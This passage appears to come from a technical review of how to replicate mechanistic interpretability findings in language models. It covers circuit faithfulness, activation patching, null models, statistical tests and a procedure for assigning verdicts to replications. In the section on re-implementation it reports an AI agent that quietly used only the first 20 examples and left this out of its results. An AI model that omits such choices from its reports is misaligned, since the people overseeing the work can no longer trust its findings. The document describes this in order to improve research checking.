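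uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for prompts on which circuits fail. They compared each circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Across a million combinations of a prompt and a source of replacement activations, the IOI circuit's average divergence was 5.15 and its worst was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts.

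This test is stricter than the original in two ways. KL divergence compares probabilities across every possible next word, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only two names. The replacement activations could also come from a sentence about a different object and place, which scrambles information the circuit was never claimed to handle. A large divergence therefore does not show that the circuit predicted the wrong name. The data also included only eight objects, too few to support a general conclusion about romance. Still, a circuit that explains the average prompt may lack components that matter on particular prompts.

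The best evidence about which circuit findings hold up comes from other models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Patching every edge would have been too slow, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. They kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance.

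Name mover heads appeared in these models after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at about the time the models learned the task. Individual heads later lost the role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. One detail differed from GPT-2 small, where some heads make the right answer less likely by suppressing the name they attend to. The corresponding heads in Pythia suppress the wrong name, which makes the right answer more likely. Tigges and colleagues scored heads with measures designed for the known roles, which makes familiar mechanisms easier to detect than unfamiliar ones.

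The algorithm and the main head roles in the IOI circuit have held up well. The list of 26 heads is an approximate description of one model on one family of sentences, and the claim that the list is complete failed even the original tests. These parts need separate scores in any holding rate, because a single verdict on the whole circuit would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Where a model stores a fact

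In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original activation at one token and one layer and measures how far the answer recovers. The answer recovered well when they restored activations at the subject's last token in the middle layers, especially the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They concluded that these blocks store facts. They supported this with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one block so that the model, for example, places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

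Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest signal. They edited many facts at different layers and found almost no such relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. The choice of layer strongly affected whether an edit worked, but knowing the tracing result for the individual fact barely improved predictions of success. Of the several variants of the editing task they tried, only one, designed to resemble tracing more closely, showed a clear positive relationship.

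Hase and colleagues did not overturn any of the original measurements. Restoring a middle-layer activation brings the answer back, and ROME changes the model's output. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and there is no strong reason why these should also be the best place to overwrite the fact. The claim that middle-layer MLP blocks help to recall facts is still reasonable, but a successful edit does not prove that the fact is stored where the edit was made.

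### Patching a single direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching a single direction in activation space can give a wrong answer, although it should be more precise than patching a whole component.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later part of the model uses it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on every normal prompt, and the model gets its answer by another route. Patching either coordinate alone from a Mary prompt into a John prompt doesn't change the output, because the first is unused and the second is 0 in both prompts. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does change it. The Mary activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along the diagonal, and the John activation (−1, 0) has −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, √2,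 along the diagonal, which moves the John activation to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes as if the diagonal stored the name.

Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect could easily select such a diagonal. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in the IOI task and in factual recall. They also showed that patching one direction is closely related to a ROME-style edit. This suggests an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues, since an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that the model does not normally use for the fact.

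Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so even a good direction will usually contain some part that has no effect by itself.

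Both sides accept that the diagonal case is possible, but they disagree about how often it misleads people and what should be called an "illusion". A replicator can check a finding by removing the part of the direction that later components do not read and patching again. In the example, the effect then disappears. If most of the effect remains, the objection does not apply to that finding.

### How small networks combine permutations

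The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues described are about networks small enough to study exhaustively. A typical network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. This is a group operation with only 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks trained to combine two reorderings represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) described a different algorithm for the same kind of task, in which neurons represent partial facts about the reorderings. For example, if the first reordering moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then the combination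 moves the object from place 1 to place 5. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer. Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the partial-facts account, because the two are mathematically related.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found structure that both earlier papers had missed and used it to bring the two explanations closer together. In an unusually demanding test, they turned the new explanation into a mathematical proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Such a proof takes less computation than trying every input only if the explanation captures how the network works. For the reordering task, proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

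Chughtai and colleagues correctly saw that the mathematics of matrix representations is relevant, but it did not fully describe the algorithm, as Stander and colleagues argued. More than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee, so the newest account may not be final either. It is discouraging that explaining tiny networks on a fully understood task was so hard, although there is no comparable way to settle disputes about larger models.

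### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sometimes two accounts conflict because both fit. Suppose that a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1. It has four hidden units, each equal to 1 under one condition and 0 otherwise: *a* when at least one input is 1, *b* when both are, *c* when only *x* is, and *d* when only *y* is. The network computes

output = ½(*a* − *b*) + ½(*c* + *d*)

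and answers "yes" if the output is above ½. Both brackets equal 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A researcher who keeps *a* and *b* and fixes *c* and *d* at their average values (¼ each) gets an output of ¾ when the answer is "yes" and ¼ when it is "no", so the circuit is right in all four cases. Keeping *c* and *d* instead, and fixing *a* and *b* at their averages (¾ and ¼), gives exactly the same outputs. The two circuits share no units and suggest different algorithms, "at least one but not both" for the first and "one alone or the other alone" for the second. With zero ablation, neither circuit's output exceeds ½, so both always answer "no".

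The completeness test from the IOI paper would catch this example, since the full network still works without *a* and *b*, but other cases are harder. An earlier paper led by Méloux examined every candidate explanation of some toy networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it found that several different circuits, and several different interpretations, could satisfy the usual criteria at once. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that no amount of the available evidence can single out one answer. This is a particular problem for replication, because two careful teams can report different circuits without either having made a mistake.

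Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied a related problem, variance in real models, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They ran EAP-IG and similar methods repeatedly on three tasks and three models, changing one thing at a time by resampling the prompts, paraphrasing them, adding noise to the interventions or altering the method's settings. Small changes often produced substantially different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes. A single run of EAP-IG is weak evidence that any particular edge matters, which also limits what the Pythia results can show about individual edges. The results on the roles of heads are less affected because Tigges and colleagues checked those separately.

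Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked different across bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

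Further tests did not support that conclusion. Edges found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished them. They did not look for specialisation at particular tokens or in features within a component, so it could still exist there.

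When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just the edges that the search picked. This more generous scoring raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, making them look far more complete than they were.

The opposite mistake is to treat a circuit as specific to a task when it is not. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated importance, then defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. The circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent across prompts, with a median of 88.6% of each prompt's components belonging to the task's circuit. For most tasks, disabling the circuit also did more damage than disabling a random set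 of components of the same size and type.

However, disabling another task's circuit did about as much damage. The difference in lost accuracy averaged only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with a second method, relevance patching (RelP). The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which seem to be useful for nearly everything. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific to their tasks, but with EAP-IG a median of only 3.9% of the neurons important for one prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

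The two methods also found largely different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

These results are a serious problem for studies that run an automatic search and present the output as the mechanism for a task. They do not transfer directly to the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, who studied attention heads by hand and tested what individual heads do. The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit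 found on either task alone was not faithful to both. A high faithfulness score on mixed prompts therefore does not show that the model handles them all in the same way.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

If many circuits are available, researchers need a score that picks the better ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness does this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked which circuit more often matched the full model's answer on new prompts (or, in the greater-than task, gave a valid answer), and whether the faithfulness score ranked that circuit higher. They call it misranking when the score ranks the other circuit higher.

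Four automatic search methods produced circuits for four language-model tasks, and KL divergence misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. Choosing at random would misrank about half, so KL divergence is informative, but a search that relies on it at every step can make many mistakes.

To test the score separately from the search, Geng and colleagues also randomly replaced some components or edges in the published circuits for the same tasks with others. The table shows how often KL divergence misranked pairs of these altered circuits under each ablation method. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The docstring task involves documentation for Python code, and the acronym task requires predicting a letter.

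| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on the greater-than task, the score was slightly worse than chance. The mistakes there were also large, with the preferred circuit doing worse on new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Under resampling, the average loss on the four tasks was 1.2 to 4.0 points.

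Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to the ablation itself. When researchers overwrite everything outside a circuit, the remaining components receive unusual inputs, and a circuit can score well because it is robust to those inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 persistent cases selected for this test. This supports the explanation for those cases but does not show how much misranking overall is due to ablation.

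The comparison is weak because the "better" circuit is better only by another test that uses ablation. KL divergence also differs from agreement on answers, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer when two options are nearly tied. Some small disagreements are therefore harmless, but a loss of 25 points is not.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all weights are zero. They then pruned every component that a simple task did not need, leaving small, readable circuits. A later replication largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary models at the same performance, although the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks.

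The replication also tested whether the pruned circuits reflect what the full model does, with worse results. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names, and the prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many pruning runs produced circuits that failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. These problems concern the pruning method and don't settle the more important claim that sparse training makes models easier to understand.

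### Circuits that held up

The greater-than circuit has one of the better records. *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and found MLP neurons that suppress years before 32 and promote later ones. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for failures, this circuit did much better than the IOI circuit. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. The simple explanation for those cases is that they combined a late starting year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with replacement activations from a sentence where almost any year would do.

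*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the same behaviour with a different method. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and traced which of their features influenced the answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The most influential group of features promoted larger numbers. In ordinary text, these features fired just before large numbers in a sequence, including prices, percentages and, in one case, a date in Roman numerals.

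The match was only partial. The original neurons adjust to the starting year, but some of the main features promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year. One could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, which suggests that the transcoders may split the comparison into many narrow pieces. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt and chose the clearest by hand, so the differences could come from the selection, the transcoders or the original account. Two methods now support the broad finding that late components push the answer towards larger numbers, but not the exact role of each component.

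*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replicated a better-known case. Researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to study how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and reported that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a different unit of analysis, individual MLP neurons. Their search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups Anthropic had reported, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

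They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor to see whether the answer changed as expected. It did for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. The exception was the "state" group, where the change did not alter the top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of 50 similar questions with the state instead of the capital.

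This replication is stronger than most in the field because so much changed between the two studies. An error specific to transcoders, or a quirk of one Claude model, could not explain both results. The grouping is weaker evidence. Arora and colleagues knew which six groups to look for, hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, and relied on descriptions written by a language model. Such descriptions did badly when Huang and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 XL. The interventions avoid most of these problems, since a wrong description would have been unlikely to predict how the answer changes. They support the claim that Llama passes through an intermediate step about Texas, but not the claim that these 23 neurons are the whole mechanism.

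## How to replicate an interpretability finding

A replication can change less than Arora and colleagues did with the Dallas question and still be useful. The procedure below starts with the wording of the claim, because a replicator who starts with the code tends to test whatever the code measures. The cost estimates are rough and assume a finding about a small open model.

| Step | Main cost | Error it catches |
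|---|---|---|
| Write the claim so that it can fail | A few hours of reading | A claim too vague to test |
| Fix the threshold | Little work, but no freedom to adjust it later | Moving the bar after seeing the result |
| Re-run the original code | Hours, mostly spent on software problems | Missing files and misreported numbers |
| Re-implement without the original conclusions | Days | Bugs and undisclosed choices |
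| Vary seeds, prompts, ablation method and model | Computing time for every variation | Chance results and overly broad claims |
| Run a null model | Often little computing time | Results that appear without the mechanism |
| Test the strongest rival explanation | A new experiment, sometimes a hard one to design | A wrong explanation of a real effect |
| Record the verdict | Under an hour | Later readers counting a doubtful finding as confirmed |

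### Four types of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong. The most familiar is estimation error, where the result depends on a particular seed, dataset or setting, or where a researcher tested many things and reported one that worked by chance. More data and statistical corrections usually fix this.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind the researcher considered fits poorly. Suppose a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, and a researcher looked only for a single direction that represents the day. The best-fitting direction would still fit badly. To catch this, a replicator has to measure how much of the behaviour the best explanation leaves unexplained.

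Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two circuits that both computed "exactly one input is 1". The remaining problem is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a researcher cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses a concept. A finding can have several of these problems at once.

### The claim and the threshold

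A testable claim names the model, the inputs, the component, the predicted effect and how far the claim is meant to extend. "These heads move names" leaves out nearly all of this, so it can't be confirmed or refuted. It could mean that disabling the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small cuts the gap between the two names' scores by at least half on newly generated IOI sentences, which is false because other heads compensate. It could also mean that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is nearly always true.

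*Position* (2026) proposes that interpretability papers state in the abstract whether a claim is causal or only an association, and list the assumptions behind any causal claim. If a paper doesn't do this, replicators can do it themselves before designing their test. They need to know whether the claim is causal to decide whether the test has to include an intervention.

The next step is to set a numerical threshold that the claim must meet. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a threshold set in advance has failed in a specific way, and researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim. Choosing the number is still a judgement, and it depends on what the claim implies. A claim that a model "represents" a concept, for example, should require performance much better than chance.

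A promise not to change the threshold is easy to break, especially when an AI agent can repeat an experiment in minutes. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study of software testing, enforced its protocol with software that would not start an experiment unless the protocol file was identical to the committed version. The researchers also never repeated a valid run in search of a better result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that models retain during training, reserved three random seeds for a later replication. The researchers trained models with those seeds but did not look at the results.

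*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that registering a study in advance can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have done it generally recommend it. The burden should be lighter for a replication, because the original team has already chosen the hypothesis and the method.

If an AI system writes or grades explanations, the protocol also needs to include the system's prompts, its sampling settings and the rules for reading its answers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) observes that a prompt tuned to get a desired answer from one model often fails on another. It proposes committing to the analysis before the model used for the final test exists. A replicator who does not want to wait for a new release can get some of the same protection by using a grader the original team did not use.

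### Re-running and re-implementing

Most of the effort in a re-run goes into getting the software to work. When Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research, checks on execution quality failed 60% of the time, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Many such errors are easy to fix, so a failed re-run is weak evidence against a finding. Missing code is more serious. One published repository lacked the scripts for two of the paper's experiments, so those experiments could not be re-run.

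The replicator also learns from the re-run which numbers to expect, so a different person, or a fresh AI session with no access to the report, should write the new implementation using only a description of the method. A third party can then compare the results.

Bai and colleagues used this arrangement to check an agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's, compared with 0.72 in the replication. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not disclosed it, whereas the replicator followed the written instructions and used them all. This shortcut was harmless here because the circuit did better on the full set, but it could just as easily have inflated the result.

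### Varying the conditions

Méloux and colleagues provide a good template for testing whether a circuit is stable. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, repeated the entire circuit search on each, and measured how many edges the resulting circuits shared. They also varied the wording, the ablation method and the search settings separately to show which of these the circuit depends on.

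Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, rather than approximating it as usual, and still found that it varied greatly between IOI prompts. But the search method also matters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) showed this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* with CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG. Both methods change the input gradually from one prompt to another and track the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to an activation. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, then adds the results.

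Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 1, and stays at 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. CEAP correctly gives an effect of 1, while EAP-IG gives ½. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A replicator who writes new templates may therefore find a different circuit even though the original is correct for the sentences it was found on. It is best to test new examples from the original template first, then new templates, and finally a different model.

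Wu and colleagues argue that extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the full model's effect is close to zero. Reporting the absolute difference alongside the percentage makes such cases easy to recognise.

### Null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple test against randomised networks. The replicator randomises the network's weights *B* times, applies the full method to each random version and records its score. The *p*-value, roughly the probability of a score at least this high if the trained network were no different from the random ones, is

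*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

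In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model learns something about geography in its layers, but much of what a probe can read was already in the embeddings. A replicator should report the gain over the null model as well as the *p*-value.

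The null model has to remove whatever the claim is about. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, while randomising all but the embeddings tests what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is overfitting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes little compute, but an ordinary linear probe can learn the rotated direction. Rotation is therefore a poor null for claims that a concept is linearly readable, but a useful one for claims about individual neurons.

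Replicators can also randomise the interpretability tool and leave the model intact, as Korznikov and colleagues did with SAEs. When they let a probe use five features instead of one, SAEs with parts frozen at random values were still only 3–8% behind fully trained ones.

### Rival explanations

A null model covers the possibility that there is nothing relevant to find. If there is something, the replicator needs the best competing explanation of it and an experiment for which that explanation and the original one predict different results.

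*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show that different circuits can reproduce the same behavior. The network's input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 reproduces the network perfectly, and so does keeping only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

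Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 refutes the B-only explanation, which gives A no role and so predicts an output of 0, when the network actually outputs 1. Forcing B to 1 refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. If no feasible intervention does, the replicator should report all the surviving explanations.

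For a probe, the usual rival explanation is memorisation, which a control task or new data can test.

### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns common claims about circuits into statistical tests, three of which are strict.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on the same prompt. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the researchers accepted anything between 40% and 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's, which they should not be if the circuit contained everything relevant.

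The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and measures how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much the score typically changes when an irrelevant edge is removed. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no larger effect, that edge is probably unnecessary. The test also corrects for the number of edges it examines.

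Two circuits in Tracr networks, where the correct circuit is known, passed all three tests. Of the circuits researchers had found in trained models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

The equivalence test ignores how much the circuit and the full model differ, so a circuit that is always worse by a trivial amount fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest can pass. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. This refutes the claim that every listed edge matters, but not the claim that the circuit is sufficient.

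A looser test compares the circuit with random circuits of a size the tester chooses. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the full model, so they are far from arbitrary selections.

A weakness of the equivalence and independence tests is that they are easier to pass with less data, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real discrepancy. A replicator can get some idea of this by deliberately damaging the circuit and checking whether it then fails.

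### Testing until something works

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the amount of data in advance. Someone who checks the result after every 100 prompts and stops when it is favourable has many chances to get a favourable result by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a way to check repeatedly without invalidating the result.

The researcher first states the population of prompts, the population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then produces an interval for the average score that is valid at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version divides the permitted error rate, δ, among all possible sample sizes. After *n* tests, the interval extends on either side of the observed average by

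√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the interval extends about 0.070 on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had committed to 2,000 tests in advance. Being free to stop at any time therefore makes the interval a little more than twice as wide.

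A more efficient version imagines, for each possible average, a gambler who bets that the true average is different. It rules out that value once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold (for δ = 0.05). This gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. Asiaee tested how much of GPT-2 small's correct behaviour on IOI returns when activations in a 13-head circuit are restored. The betting version needed 102 tests to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,875.

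An analyst may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This biases a plain average, so the method still draws some tests from the original population and gives less weight to the cases it oversamples. This removes the bias but does not necessarily save time. In a five-seed comparison on an image classifier, the best adaptive strategy needed a median of 118 tests to establish that an explanation was poor, while ordinary sampling needed 88. The adaptive strategy needed about three times as many tests as ordinary sampling to confirm a good explanation.

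Scanning many components requires a further correction. If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one, they can divide the 5% error rate by 144, which gives an error rate of about 0.035% per head. Changing the score, the prompts or the claim after a disappointing result counts as another test, which the interval for a single score does not account for.

Even a valid interval may give little information about the mechanism. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, circuits with 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%, so the score barely distinguishes them. The method also treats any recovery above 100% as 100%, which could hide the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit.

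### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent reports that layer 10 of a language model represents whether a city is on the coast. The agent collected 2,000 sentences mentioning 200 cities, half of them coastal, and trained a linear probe on the activations at each city's name. The probe classified held-out sentences with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers in this example are made up.

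Before running anything, a replicator writes down a claim and a threshold: a linear probe on layer 10 has at least 75% accuracy at identifying coastal cities absent from its training data. A re-run gives 84%. A new implementation with five seeds gives 83–85%, and many people would call the finding replicated.

The agent split the probe's data by sentence, so the test sentences mention the same cities as the training sentences. The replicator runs a control task that assigns each city one random label and uses it in every sentence. The probe scores 79% on this task. Its selectivity, the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, is only 5 points, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising cities.

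Next, the replicator keeps the model's embeddings and randomises its layers 100 times. Probes on these networks average 77%, and the best reaches 81%. None matches the trained network, so *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. The trained layers add about 7 points, much less than the probe's 34-point lead over guessing.

Finally, the replicator tests the original probe on 60 new cities, with ten sentences each, and accuracy falls to 58%. Sentences about the same city are not independent, so it is safer to treat this as 60 observations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 71%, entirely below the threshold. The probe mostly detects particular cities. Layer 10 may still contain weak information about coasts, but the agent's result is poor evidence for it.

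### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When to record it | Result in the city example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The effect clears the threshold across the stated scope, and neither a null model nor the main rival accounts for it | Accuracy clearly above 75% on new cities, and much lower in random networks |
| Holds more narrowly | The effect clears the threshold in only part of the stated scope | Accuracy clearly above 75% for new European cities only |
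| Numbers recur but explanation fails | The original measurement repeats, but further tests remove its support for the claim | 84% on the original cities, but below 75% on new ones |
| Fails | The original measurement does not repeat in a replication that passes its own checks | About 50% on the original cities |
| Inconclusive | The data or the experiment cannot settle the question | An interval from 65% to 85% on new cities |

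The invented finding gets the third verdict. It does not hold more narrowly, because "the probe recognises these 200 cities" is a different claim from the one about coasts, not a narrower version of it.

The second verdict is the easiest to abuse, since almost any failed claim will hold for some subset of the data. A replicator should use it only for a subset named in advance or confirmed on fresh data. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) applied a version of this check to its own results on Mamba-2, a language model with a different architecture from the transformers discussed so far. It repeated 102 experimental conditions on a second collection of text. One pattern involving line breaks did not replicate, and the paper now describes it as specific to the first collection.

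Replications should also keep "inconclusive" as a separate category. *Natural Ungrokking* marks a prediction as unscoreable, rather than passed or failed, if the measuring method or the intervention fails a validity check. Counting such cases as failures would lower the holding rate for reasons unrelated to the findings.

### False findings and faulty replications

When a replication disagrees with the original, an error in the replicator's own code is an obvious possible cause. The best check is to run the code on a case with a known answer. If a circuit-finding method misses the known circuit in a Tracr network, it isn't reliable enough to use on GPT-2 small, provided that the circuit and the method assume the same kind of ablation. For real language models, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, which a replicator can use to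 check whether their code gets roughly the published score for a standard method. A match shows that the code works like other people's, though all of it could share a flaw.

Swapping the code and the data separately helps locate the problem. If the original code works on new data but the new code fails on the original data, the likely cause is a bug or an undocumented setting. If both implementations work on the original data but fail on the new data, the finding is probably narrower than claimed. When the two implementations disagree on the same data, the replicator can compare tokens, activations and scores in turn until they find the first difference.

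The replication also has to be large enough to detect the claimed effect. Some methods are unreliable even when skilled researchers use them, as CCS was on GPT-style models. A replicator should therefore try several seeds and ask the original team about known difficulties before recording a failure. If nobody can explain a discrepancy after these checks, it is inconclusive.

### Extra records for AI-assisted findings

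A human researcher can often remember why they abandoned an analysis, but an AI agent's reasons may disappear when the session ends. An AI-assisted finding therefore needs some additional records:

- the exact model version, prompts and sampling settings, along with any human corrections during the work
- the original plan and a dated list of departures from it
- complete logs of commands, outputs and errors, including automatic substitutions
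- every discarded run, hypothesis and metric, with the reason for discarding it
- the raw answers of any AI system that labelled or graded results
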